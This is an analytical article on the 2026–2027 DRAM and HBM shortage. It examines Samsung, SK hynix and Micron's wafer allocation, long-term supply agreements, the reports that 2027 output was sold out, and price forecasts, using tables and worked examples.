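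Delaying a line's conversion from HBM3E to HBM4 does not by itself produce any DDR5, because the line still makes HBM. The delay can free some wafers indirectly, since HBM4 needs more wafers per gigabyte than HBM3E.

In July, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly using any additional or flexible capacity for server DDR5 and other conventional memory, while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised to customers (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). The evidence fits this limited shift better than a general retreat from HBM. By November, SK hynix was discussing orders for more HBM4 packaging and testing equipment, which it planned to run fully in the first half of 2027, according to equipment suppliers cited by 권 (2026), in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*.

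### Samsung's plans for P4

Samsung was reportedly preparing to make more HBM at P4, its newest and largest memory factory, in Pyeongtaek. According to Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch*, Korean reports said a new line there would have a capacity of 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month by the first quarter of 2027, use Samsung's 1c process and prioritize HBM. Borecraft, a blog that drafts its articles with AI assistance, based its main claim on a DigiTimes article but had seen only the headline and opening. An earlier report relayed by TrendForce said Samsung planned to raise 1c output to about 150,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

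Neither figure shows how many wafers HBM will use, because Samsung can make both HBM4 and DDR5 chips with the 1c process. On the April call, Samsung said it had sold all the HBM4 capacity it had prepared but gave no figures for the size or timing of its expansion. The reported plan to use P4 mostly for HBM is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

Samsung can use P4's new lines for HBM without cutting its current output of conventional DRAM, whereas converting existing lines would reduce that output. Buyers of conventional DRAM would still lose the increase in supply they would otherwise have received from the new lines.

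SK hynix led the HBM market and could slow down without immediately losing its lead. Samsung was behind but had a chance to catch up while SK hynix's HBM4 was late. It began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 and had sold more than $1 billion of it by June, according to Korean reports cited by TrendForce. TrendForce also reported in its June bulletin that Samsung aimed to double its HBM shipments in 2027. Micron, too, reported more than $1 billion in HBM4 sales and promised to make as much as it could (Kim, 2026, *Micron joins Samsung in reporting $1B-plus in HBM4 sales*).

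In the June analysis that reported the crossover, TrendForce still expected the three makers' HBM share of DRAM wafers to grow, from 18% at the end of 2025 to 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027.

### Why makers keep making HBM

Much of the 2026 output was already under contract. According to Financial News, SK hynix had completed talks with major customers over 2026 HBM supply by October 2025, before most of the rise in conventional memory prices. It could not cancel those deliveries when DDR5 became more valuable. In the second quarter, Samsung's DRAM revenue rose 63.4% from the previous quarter, while that of SK hynix, which depends more on HBM, rose 37.9% (Evertiq). HBM's fixed prices explain only part of the difference, because Samsung also increased its bit shipments by more than its rivals did.

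Makers also want to remain suppliers to the companies that design AI processors. A designer plans each processor around a particular generation of HBM, so a maker that drops out may have to wait for the next generation to win the business back. SK hynix said on its January earnings call that customers were prioritizing its products in their orders, citing both its technology and the trust it had built with them (The Korea Times' *SK hynix eyes ‘overwhelming dominance’ in HBM4 competition* (2026)).

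HBM customers also buy conventional memory. In June the major suppliers could fill only about 60% of Nvidia's orders for low-power DRAM, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026). Without HBM there would be fewer AI servers, so memory makers would sell less of the other memory that goes into them.

The formula also uses current prices, which would change if makers switched many wafers. If all three makers moved every HBM wafer to conventional DRAM, conventional supply would rise by a little under 30%. Prices would probably fall steeply, and the makers would also lose their HBM revenue. A company with more than a third of the DRAM market has to account for this effect, although a company moving only a few wafers can ignore it.

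### HBM prices for 2027

Makers also expected HBM to be more profitable in 2027. In May TrendForce described the higher margins on server modules as temporary and expected HBM prices to catch up (TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026)). By June suppliers were asking for price increases that would make an HBM wafer worth about as much as a conventional one, and the talks had stalled. They were still unresolved on August 17 (TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026)). A week later Samsung had reached the final stage of its own negotiations (Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026)).

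Price forecasts for 2027 differ widely. In June TrendForce expected contract prices to rise to several times their 2026 level. In August Goldman Sachs forecast an average of $17 per gigabyte, up 44%, which implies about $11.80 for 2026. UBS forecast a rise of about 79%, which would give about $21 from the same 2026 price, though UBS may have used a different one.

The last column below is each HBM price divided by a trade ratio of three, which gives the conventional DRAM price at which the two would earn the same per wafer.

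| HBM price | Per gigabyte of HBM | Break-even conventional price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2026, implied by Goldman Sachs | $11.80 | $3.90 |
| SK hynix HBM4, 2026 | about $15 | $5.10 |
| Samsung HBM4, reported asking price, 2026 | about $19 | $6.50 |
| Average for 2027, Goldman Sachs | $17 | $5.70 |
| Average for 2027, with the rise forecast by UBS | about $21 | $7.00 |

At the end of September an 8-gigabyte DDR5 laptop module had an average contract price of $133, or about $16.60 per gigabyte, according to TrendForce (2026). HBM would need to sell for about $50 per gigabyte to be as profitable. Goldman's forecast for the HBM price is a third of that, and the UBS figure is a little over 40%. At Goldman's price, the two would be equally profitable only if conventional DRAM prices fell by about two-thirds. If conventional prices stayed the same, HBM prices would have to rise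 about as much as TrendForce predicted in June, to about four times the 2026 average.

Nvidia may be able to pay more. It reportedly planned to raise its server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, and Fubon Research estimated that it could keep a gross margin of 75–80% even if HBM4 cost it nearly twice as much as HBM3E, according to TrendForce. But $50 a gigabyte is much higher than that. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra processor is due to have 384 gigabytes of HBM, so paying $50 instead of $17 would add about $12,700 to the cost of each processor. Nvidia was also considering stacks of eight chips instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, partly because it expected DRAM to remain scarce through 2027.

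## July to October 2026: buyers reserve the 2027 supply

While 2027 HBM prices were still being negotiated, memory makers began to commit their other products years ahead. On July 30, 2026, Samsung announced five-year agreements with five large data center customers and said it was close to signing five more customers whose demand came from AI. With those signed, it expected 60–70% of its capacity for DRAM and NAND (the flash memory in storage drives) to be under long-term agreements, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약*. A day earlier, SK hynix said it had finished negotiations with more than ten customers, according to Money Today's *SK Hynix Secures Demand Visibility Through Five-Year Long-Term Supply Contract* (2026).

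Samsung did not name its customers. Fortune (2026) suggests that the first five may be Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) reports that people in the Korean chip industry make the same guess and mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom as possible members of the second group.

By then nearly every customer wanted such an agreement, and Samsung said it could not supply them all. The Investor's *Chipmaker posts record earnings as customers rush for long-term supply deals* reports that Samsung was negotiating mainly with customers that could give it a clear view of their future demand. That probably favored cloud companies, which plan data centers years ahead, over makers of televisions or routers. Samsung also wanted to keep 30–40% of its capacity outside the agreements so that it could adjust supply, as 董 reports in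 *三星电话会：存储供不应求“明年比今年更紧张*, so the 60–70% target was also a limit.

### How a long-term agreement works

An LTA commits the customer to buy the agreed volumes and the maker to supply them. The usual term is now five years, up from three in 2025, according to 박. Samsung and its customers can also negotiate a one-year extension each year. If a customer signs in 2026 for supply until 2030, the two sides can add 2031 a year later. A customer that doesn't get an extension still has about four years of supply left in which to find another source.

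Memory makers and buyers usually reset the price every year or half-year to reflect the market, within limits. Samsung has set a minimum price for conventional products, high enough to cover the risk that prices fall after it has paid for new factories. SK hynix's prices move with the market within a range agreed with each customer, as 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

Samsung said in July that it had received about a quarter of the agreed prepayments, which serve as a kind of deposit, but confidentiality agreements kept it from giving the total. Its contract liabilities, the money it had received for goods it had not yet delivered, rose by 8.5 trillion won to 23.6 trillion between the end of March and the end of June, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'*. If the whole increase came from memory prepayments and was the quarter Samsung meant,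 the total would be about 34 trillion won, or $24 billion.

That estimate could be far off, because Samsung sells many other things and some deposits may have arrived in July. But even $24 billion would equal only about three weeks of Samsung's memory revenue, which was 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Samsung's finance chief still told shareholders that the deposits might affect free cash flow, which determines shareholder payouts (transcript in Stock Alarm, 2026).

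Micron has disclosed that by the end of July it had signed 16 agreements, 14 of which had a combined minimum value of about $100 billion. Customers had provided $22 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash deposits. Micron's contracts also have a "take-or-pay" clause, which requires customers to pay a certain amount even if they do not take the memory they ordered. SK hynix and Samsung use purchase commitments and deposits to hold customers to their orders. The terms that the makers have made public mostly bind the buyer, with little about what a maker owes if it delivers late.

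### What each side gains and gives up

Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy 10 million gigabytes of memory a year for five years. The price follows the market but cannot go below $9 or above $18 per gigabyte. (The numbers are invented, since the real limits are confidential.)

| Market price per gigabyte | Contract price | Yearly cost under the contract | Yearly cost at the market price | Difference for the buyer |
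|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $18 | $180 million | $240 million | saves $60 million |
| $15 | $15 | $150 million | $150 million | none |
| $5 | $9 | $90 million | $50 million | pays $40 million extra |

When the market rises to $24, the maker gives up $60 million a year that another buyer would have paid. In return, it knows the contract will bring in at least $90 million a year, or $450 million over the term, which helps it decide whether to build a factory that will take more than three years to finish. The cloud company accepts the risk of overpaying because a memory shortage could cost it more by leaving it with a data center full of expensive processors that are of little use.

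The committed quantity can hurt the buyer more than the floor price. If the cloud company needs only 6 million gigabytes in the bad year but has to pay the floor price for all 10 million, it spends $90 million, while the memory it needs would cost $30 million at the market price. It pays $15 for each gigabyte it uses, three times the market price.

A contract with a floor and no ceiling would be much worse for the buyer. The cloud company would still get its memory when the market rose to $24, but it would pay the full $240 million. Samsung mentioned only a floor in July, so some of its customers may have secured their supply without much protection from higher prices. But ceilings seem to be common. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* describes LTAs as including price bands and expects price rises to slow as makers sign more LTAs. It also estimates that the agreements last three years on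 average, shorter than the five years makers describe.

There is some evidence that the bands were already holding prices down. Morningstar's *Samsung* estimates that Samsung's DRAM prices rose 42% in the second quarter, against a forecast of 48%, and suggests that LTAs may have covered more of its sales than expected. Samsung itself put the rise in the mid-40% range, only a few points below the forecast, and forecasts can miss by that much for many reasons.

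A deposit discourages a buyer from walking away unless prices fall far enough. Micron's cash deposits are about 18% of the minimum value of its contracts. At that rate, the cloud company in the example would deposit $81 million. If the market price fell to $5 after the first year, the company would still owe $360 million for the remaining four years, while the same memory would cost $200 million elsewhere. Leaving would save it $160 million, about twice the deposit it could lose. The deposit alone would be enough to keep the company in the contract only while the market price stayed above about $7. Below that, the maker would have to enforce the contract in court or hope that the buyer feared being last in line in the next shortage. The new agreements have not yet been through a slump.

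LTAs concentrate an existing shortage on the buyers who have not signed one. Suppose makers can produce 100 units of memory, customers want 115, and contracts guarantee 70 of the units produced. Customers without contracts want 45 units but have only 30 to share, so they get two-thirds of what they ordered. If the makers rationed everyone equally, each customer would get 87%.

### The first reports that 2027 was sold out

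On August 4, five days after Samsung's call, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported, citing industry sources, that manufacturers had completed "much of" their negotiations over 2027 allocations. This is a weaker claim than the one in the headline. A customer that knows its allocation may still have to agree on a price. HBM cannot have been sold out at agreed prices, because talks over its 2027 price were still unresolved nearly two weeks later.

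On September 30, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that buyers had committed to more than 75% of the company's planned 2027 production, according to EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026).

### Checking KB Securities' 80%

On October 20 the Korean brokerage KB Securities estimated that buyers had booked 80% of Samsung's planned 2027 memory output. It said that five-year agreements covered 70% of conventional DRAM and NAND, and that separate commitments covered all the HBM. Kim Dong-won, its head of research, said large cloud companies were competing for the remaining 20%.

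If HBM's share of total output is *h*, the three percentages fit together only if:

0.7 × (1 − *h*) + *h* = 0.8

This gives *h* = 1/3, so HBM would have to be a third of Samsung's memory output. EconoTimes does not say how KB measured output, but the likely measures can be tested against other figures.

| Measure of output | HBM share | Resulting share booked |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM bits, three makers, 2026 | 9% | 73% |
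| DRAM wafers, three makers, end of 2026 | 22% | 77% |
| DRAM wafers, three makers, end of 2027 | 30% | 79% |
| Samsung's memory revenue, Q3 2026 | 8% | 72% |
| The same revenue, with HBM volume and price both doubled | 26% | 78% |

The bit and wafer shares come from TrendForce. The revenue share uses Bernstein's estimate of $8.7 billion for Samsung's HBM and about $106 billion for all its memory. The last row assumes that Samsung doubles its HBM shipments, as it reportedly planned to do in 2027, and that the price rises 100%, the low end of KB's 100–150% forecast. It also assumes that other memory revenue stays the same.

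Bits are clearly the wrong measure, and including NAND would make HBM's share even smaller. DRAM wafers come close by the end of 2027, but KB's estimate also covers NAND, which Samsung makes on separate wafers. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*, gives the 70% for conventional DRAM alone, and wafers would fit that version well. Revenue could also fit if KB rounded 78% up to 80%, though the doubling in the table is generous because Samsung's HBM sales were already growing quickly in the third quarter.

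The simple average of 70% for conventional DRAM, 70% for NAND and 100% for HBM is exactly 80%, so the overall figure may be just that average. That would treat the three products as equally large, which they are not. The match may be a coincidence, but a simple average would explain the missing third without any measure of output.

For a buyer of ordinary memory, the 70% figure matters more than the 80%. If all the HBM is taken, the only supply left is conventional DRAM or NAND, which by KB's figures amounts to 30% of conventional output.

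### SK hynix counts orders it has not signed

SK hynix said on its October 28 earnings call that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. This counted both the volumes in its long-term agreements and the demand it was still discussing with customers (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

The signed part was much smaller. Agreements with 14 customers covered more than 50% of SK hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The company gave no equivalent figure for 2029. It planned to keep the contracted share about the same in later years and use the rest of its capacity flexibly as the market changed, according to 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. Because SK hynix intends to leave up to half of its capacity outside long-term agreements, "sold out" here is closer to a forecast that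 it will easily find buyers than a report of completed sales.

The forecast may well be right. SK hynix said the demand under discussion came from specific purchase plans and was very likely to turn into orders. But a plan is easier to cancel than a contract with a deposit, and plans for 2029 depend on how much cloud companies can still afford to spend on AI by then.

HBM for 2027 was more certain. According to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*, SK hynix had agreed on volume and price with its main customers and expected the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow significantly. The word "narrow" suggests that SK hynix still expected conventional DRAM to be more profitable.

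Customers were asking SK hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. 董's headline applies that ratio to demand in general, but the company was answering a question about HBM. The ratio probably also overstates what customers would buy, because in a shortage they have reason to ask several makers for the same memory and cancel what they do not need. Deposits discourage this, but customers pay nothing to make a request.

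SK hynix presented customers' plans for shorter HBM stacks as another sign of scarcity. The same 96 memory chips can make eight stacks of twelve or twelve stacks of eight, so a processor designer with a limited supply of chips can equip more processors by using shorter stacks. The company said it had not changed its long-term view of HBM demand, partly because each chip in the next generation, HBM4E, would hold more data.

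### Samsung's October call

On October 29 Samsung said it had signed long-term agreements (LTAs) with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more, some close to signing. Phone and car makers had joined AI companies in asking for agreements, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) adds network companies to the list.

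Samsung also said its 2027 HBM was sold out. This was a stronger claim than SK hynix's about 2029, because Samsung had finished price negotiations and reached its target level. 권 reports that customers continued to ask for more.

Samsung did not say the same about conventional DRAM. Some customers with long-term agreements had asked for extra memory within the years already covered. Samsung was studying whether it could produce more but said it had little room to do so. Requests to extend agreements into later years had also far exceeded its expectations. These remarks suggest that Samsung had very little uncommitted supply, though it did not say that all of its supply was committed.

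Samsung also specified that its 60–70% target referred to its production capacity in 2030, which leaves the 2027 share unspecified. Suppose its capacity grows from 100 units in 2027 to 130 in 2030, and contracts cover 65% of 2030 capacity, or about 85 units. If customers take the same amount every year, the contracts would cover 85% of production in 2027. If they start with 50 units and take more as new factories open, the contracts would cover half of production that year.

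KB's estimate that agreements covered 70% of conventional output in 2027 may therefore draw on information beyond Samsung's public statements, or KB may have applied the top of the July range to the wrong year. Four weeks after the call, Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked*, relayed a broader claim that Samsung had secured orders for most of its memory capacity for the next three years.

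## November 2026: the report that Samsung's 2027 DRAM was effectively sold out

On November 21, 2026, the South Korean outlet Economy Tribune, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that contracts already covered most of Samsung's memory capacity for 2027 to 2029. *Samsung's Memory Is Almost Fully Booked Through 2029* (Faisal, 2026) gives a full account in English, including the claim that wafer capacity for conventional DRAM in 2027 was "effectively exhausted". Three weeks before the Tribune's report, Samsung had said that its 2027 HBM was sold out, but it had not said so of conventional DRAM.

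### How the report spread

One Percent Lows, a site covering PC hardware and games, published an English summary the same day, *Samsung memory production capacity reportedly booked through 2029* (2026), and labeled it an unconfirmed report. On November 23, Hüber wrote in German in *RAM-Krise* that Samsung had officially sold its 2027 HBM, and that the remaining claims, which extended to 2029, came from reports. The next day, Asztalos (2026) cited and linked to Economy Tribune's article in the Hungarian-language *Továbbra sem látszik a memóriaválság vége*.

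The Chinese financial news service Cailian (CLS) published two items on November 24. The longer one, 财联社's *三星2027至2029年存储产能据悉大部分已被锁定 部分客户寻求将长约延至2031年* (2026), cites "media" reports and people familiar with the matter but names no outlet. A short market note a few hours later, in 东方财富网's *三星2027至2029年存储产能已近售罄 算力基建对存储需求有望延续* (2026), repeated the main claims and listed Chinese memory stocks. Neither item added original reporting about Samsung's capacity. Shaik relayed the story on November 26.

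These seven articles appear to rest on one Korean article with anonymous sources, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The wording also became stronger as other outlets repeated the story. Faisal and Asztalos both report Economy Tribune's claim as being that *most* of the capacity was taken, which could mean 55% or 95%. The longer Chinese item has "most" in its headline but "nearly sold out" in its first paragraph. The market note has only "nearly sold out", and Shaik's headline describes the capacity as "already booked".

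Some of the story was also old. A Korea Daily headline on November 1 had described both Samsung and SK hynix as sold out until 2029. The claim about 2027 dates to at least August 4, when DIGITIMES's *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026) reported that all three makers had sold out of both DRAM and HBM for 2027. Han's English version for DIGITIMES the same day was more cautious.

### The claims one by one

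Some of the November claims concerned Samsung and others the whole industry. Samsung had confirmed only a few of them.

| Claim | Whom it concerns | What Samsung had said by then |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts cover most memory capacity for 2027–2029 | Samsung | No figure for those years, only a target of 60–70% of 2030 capacity |
| Conventional DRAM wafer capacity for 2027 is effectively exhausted | The industry or Samsung, depending on the article | Not confirmed; it had little room to add supply |
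| Makers can meet only 60–70% of demand | The leading makers | No figure, but supply was far short of demand |
| DRAM bit supply will grow by at most 20–25% in a year | The industry | Not confirmed |
| Customers want more memory than their agreements provide | Samsung | Confirmed on October 29 |
| Some customers want agreements that run to 2031 | Samsung | Confirmed that customers want extensions |
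| HBM for 2027 is sold out | Samsung | Confirmed on October 29 |

The claim about conventional DRAM is the least clear, because it may refer to Samsung or to the whole industry. 财联社 gives it together with figures for the leading makers, so it seems to describe the industry. Faisal and One Percent Lows put it directly after Samsung's statement about HBM, so readers would naturally apply it to Samsung. One Percent Lows also uses the weaker phrase "nearly exhausted". An industry-wide sellout would have to include Samsung, which has more than a third of the market, but would not mean Samsung was shorter of memory than its rivals.

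Agreements to 2031 are less remarkable than they sound, because Samsung's contracts are extended yearly and one that runs to 2030 reaches 2031 at its first extension. According to 권, Samsung said on the October call that it had nearly finished discussing extensions with some customers. The date had also been public since September 1, when the headline of TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) mentioned a report that Samsung was locking in 70% of its capacity through 2031.

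Bit supply is forecast to grow at least as fast as the roughly 20% that Micron expected for the industry in 2026, but that is low compared with what buyers want. Part of the growth may come from increases that makers achieve before 2027. Samsung expected its DRAM shipments to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (2026).

Suppose that Samsung ships 100 units in each of the first three quarters of 2026 and 117 in the fourth, for a total of 417. If it then ships 117 in every quarter of 2027, the total for that year is 468, or 12% more. About half of the reported maximum growth would therefore come from an increase that was complete by January. (Shipments can also rise because a maker sells from stock, so they are only a rough guide to production.)

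### What "effectively sold out" can mean

The firmest sales fix both volume and price, as Samsung had done for its 2027 HBM. Long-term agreements are less firm because the price can still change.

A yearly allocation is looser still. 鲍 (2026), citing the August DIGITIMES report in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*, writes that each maker decides internally how to divide its output and then tells customers how much they will get. These customers include small and medium-sized buyers that had an allocation in 2026 but to which the maker may not want to commit for years. The important months are July and August, but some companies did not know this. Those that did kept quiet because more applicants would have meant smaller shares. Such an allocation can leave the price to later talks.

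The loosest use of "sold out" includes orders still under negotiation. SK hynix counted such orders when it described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. Apple's order from Samsung may be another example. According to a November 17 report that 财联社 relayed, Samsung and Apple were finalizing a DRAM agreement of four to five years, due to start in the first half of 2027, that would set a minimum volume and let the price follow the market. Samsung has presumably planned its 2027 production with Apple in mind, so it may regard that memory as sold even though Apple could still have decided not to sign.

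These differences explain how Samsung could be effectively sold out when five-year agreements covered only about 70% of its conventional output, as KB Securities estimated in October. Suppose that Samsung plans to make 100 units of conventional DRAM in 2027:

- Long-term agreements cover 70 units.
- Samsung allocates 20 units to smaller customers for the year.
- Customers are still negotiating over the last 10 units.

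Only the 70 comes from KB; the other two numbers are invented. Samsung has nothing to offer a new customer, so "effectively sold out" is a fair description. But 30 units have no multi-year contract, their price may still be open, and 10 of them could become available if the talks fail.

Samsung still intended to sell the capacity it kept outside long-term agreements. This may also be why KB found 20% of Samsung's total output unbooked in October, even though DIGITIMES's sources had said in August that everything was taken. KB could have been counting contracts while the sources counted allocations.

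If the November claim was about the whole industry, even more of the supply described as sold out must have been covered only by allocations or unfinished talks. In July, analysts cited by TrendForce estimated that long-term agreements could cover nearly half of the world's DRAM capacity by 2027, including HBM. If HBM takes 20–30% of wafers and all of it is under contract, the agreements would cover only about 30–40% of the remaining capacity. That estimate was probably too low by November, since makers had signed many more customers, but it is far below 100%.

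The most clearly identified source for a 2027 sellout is Chen Libai, chairman of the Taiwanese memory-module maker Adata. According to 鲍, Chen said in August that the three makers' 2027 capacity had long been sold out. Adata is in a good position to know because it buys memory chips, but it also sells memory from stock, which gains value when customers expect a shortage.

If conditions change, a maker can reduce next year's allocation without breaking a contract, and a customer can drop an order before signing it. Even five-year contracts may not hold. In *Five-Year Memory Chip Contract to Boost Revenue Stability*, Kim and Song (2026) consider renegotiation inevitable if the market turns down.

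### How much of demand makers were meeting

The figure of 60–70% also dates from August or earlier. In 鲍's account, people in the industry estimated that makers could usually supply 60–70% of the amount that buyers had originally aimed for. By November this had become the share of "customer demand" that makers could meet. A buyer's target is easier to inflate than its actual need, so the change of wording matters. (The figure has nothing to do with Samsung's plan to put 60–70% of its capacity under long-term agreements, although several articles give both.)

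If makers meet 65% of demand, customers want about 154 units for every 100 factories produce. The November articles added that the shortage could get worse in 2027. That depends on how fast demand grows, because supply will grow too.

Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, expected total memory demand to rise by 50–60% in 2027, according to 鲍. If supply grew by 20–25%, makers could then meet only about half of demand. If demand instead grew by 22%, as in the industry projections that Digital Citizen published, they could meet 64–67%, and the shortage would hardly change. Chey's group controls SK hynix, which was selling multi-year contracts to customers worried about a worsening shortage.

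By contrast, the consulting firm Sigmaintell said in September that it expected the gap between DRAM supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as capacity expanded and demand patterns shifted (Chiang, 2026).

All these percentages also depend on price. A phone maker that wants 10 million gigabytes at last year's price may want only 7 million at this year's. The amount customers want is defined only at a given price, and none of the November articles specifies one.

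### Why orders can exceed real need

Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order have reason to order more. Suppose they need 100 units in total and makers can produce 90. In each round, makers fill the same share of every order, and buyers then increase their next orders to try to get all 100.

| Round | Units ordered | Units delivered | Share of orders filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
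| 2 | 111 | 90 | 81% |
| 3 | 123 | 90 | 73% |
| 4 | 137 | 90 | 66% |

By the fourth round, makers can fill only 66% of orders, which is within the range reported in November, although the real shortage is still 10%. No buyer gains from the larger orders, but a buyer that ordered only what it needed while the others inflated their orders would get less than its share.

Customers add to the total when they place duplicate orders with several makers or order early, as with the 2027 orders that Seok reported in April. Ordering early lengthens the queue but doesn't increase the amount of memory the customer will eventually use.

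Samsung said in July that unmet demand from 2026 was being carried over into 2027 and adding to the pressure on supply, according to *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics*, a report by asiae.co.kr. Some of this demand is real, since a cloud company that could not equip a data center in 2026 will probably still want to do so a year later. But a laptop maker that redesigned a model to use less memory, or sold fewer machines, may never need the chips it could not get.

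Inflated orders can vanish quickly. If makers in the example raised production from 90 units to 100, buyers would no longer have a reason to exaggerate, and orders would fall from 137 to 100. The makers would see a 27% drop in orders even though their customers needed as much memory as before.

There is little direct evidence of how much buyers inflated their orders in 2026. Deposits gave makers some protection, since a cloud company that has paid a deposit on five years of memory is unlikely to have ordered twice what it needs. The 60–70% figure is more doubtful because it includes requests that nobody had yet paid for.

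### What evidence there was of a move to HBM

Many of the November articles explained the shortage by saying that makers had moved capacity to HBM, but they gave much less evidence of how many wafers had moved. Rojas, writing on November 25, describes a hypothetical factory that once split its output between server memory and laptop chips and now runs more and more HBM lines. Rojas supports this example with rising DRAM prices, the trade ratio, and Samsung's share of the HBM market, which rose from 21% to 33% between the first and second quarters.

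None of these measures how many wafers makers moved to HBM. Prices also rise when demand grows, and the trade ratio shows how much conventional DRAM output a move would give up, not whether one took place. Samsung's market share could have risen partly because SK hynix's HBM4 was late. Faisal likewise explains that HBM uses a lot of DRAM wafer capacity but doesn't say how much of it makers moved.

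Korean exports of DRAM used in AI chips, which includes both HBM and LPDDR, fell from about 682 million units in May to 592 million in July, according to trade data reported by TrendForce. Their value rose from $11.43 billion to $13.55 billion, so the average price per unit rose 37%. Makers may have produced less memory for AI, or they may have switched from LPDDR to HBM, which would also reduce the number of units and raise the average price if an HBM stack and a single LPDDR chip each count as one unit.

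Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, gave a better indication on September 29. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) reports that Kim expected HBM to use nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20%. Although the forecast is close enough to TrendForce's estimates that the two may not be independent, it comes from a named executive at the largest DRAM maker.

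If total wafer capacity grows by 12%, as in the projections used earlier, 100 wafers become 112. HBM's part rises from 20 to about 34, and the part left for conventional DRAM falls from 80 to 78. That is a loss of 2%, whereas the earlier projections, in which HBM took only half of the new wafers, gave conventional DRAM an increase of 7.5%. (卜 suggests that the effect on conventional supply could be two or three times the change in HBM's share, which repeats Rojas's mistake about the trade ratio.)

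Kim's forecast also makes the reported 20–25% growth in bit supply look optimistic. At a trade ratio of three, the 112 wafers would produce only 3% more memory in total than the original 100. To reach 20–25%, makers would need to get 16–21% more memory from each wafer by moving to finer processes and improving yields.

卜 reports industry estimates from the Seoul Economic Daily that Samsung will start about 180,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027. That is a 39% increase, but Samsung reportedly aimed to double its HBM shipments, so each wafer would have to yield 44% more memory. That seems unlikely because the chips in the next generation, HBM4E, are larger, as Samsung said in October, according to 권. Either the shipment target is too high or Samsung will need more wafers than estimated.

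Samsung was reportedly preparing a new line at its P4 factory that would process 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. That line could handle the extra 70,000 wafers a month needed to meet the estimate, so Samsung would not have to convert any existing lines from conventional DRAM. But doubling its shipments at the current yield would take an extra 180,000 wafers a month, which is more than the new line could process.

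## November and December 2026: what buyers of conventional memory faced

In October 2026 the average contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached $27.50, up 5.8% from September, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), which cites TrendForce's price service, DRAMeXchange. The chip is the usual benchmark for PC memory prices. It cost $2.90 in June 2016, when the price series began, and $2.10 in May 2025.

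### Contract prices rise more slowly

Rojas's claim that October was the 19th monthly record in a row cannot be right, because the chip still cost less in May 2025 than in 2016. 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), published on December 1, counts November as only the eighth monthly rise in a row. The figure of 19 may be a count of months without a fall, which would fit if the price was unchanged in March 2026.

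The price rose to another record in November, but by less than the previous 5.8%, because PC demand was weak. It was therefore between $27.50 and about $29.10, the price after another 5.8% rise.

DDR5 prices also rose. A 16-gigabit chip sold for about $52 in October, $2 more than in September, according to 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026). (The article gives the capacity as 16GB, but the price is for a single chip, so it must mean gigabits.) That works out to $26 per gigabyte, slightly less than the older DDR4, which cost more mainly because makers were retiring it. AI also added to demand for DDR4. Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, linked the summer's DDR4 price increases to a shortage of data center storage drives, many of which contain some DRAM to keep track of where data is stored.

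Some makers asked for price increases of 15–20% in talks over fourth-quarter contracts, but buyers had begun to resist, and large deals stalled as a result, 财联社 reports. TrendForce still expected PC memory prices to rise 13–18% in the quarter. It forecast a 10–15% rise for conventional DRAM as a whole, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

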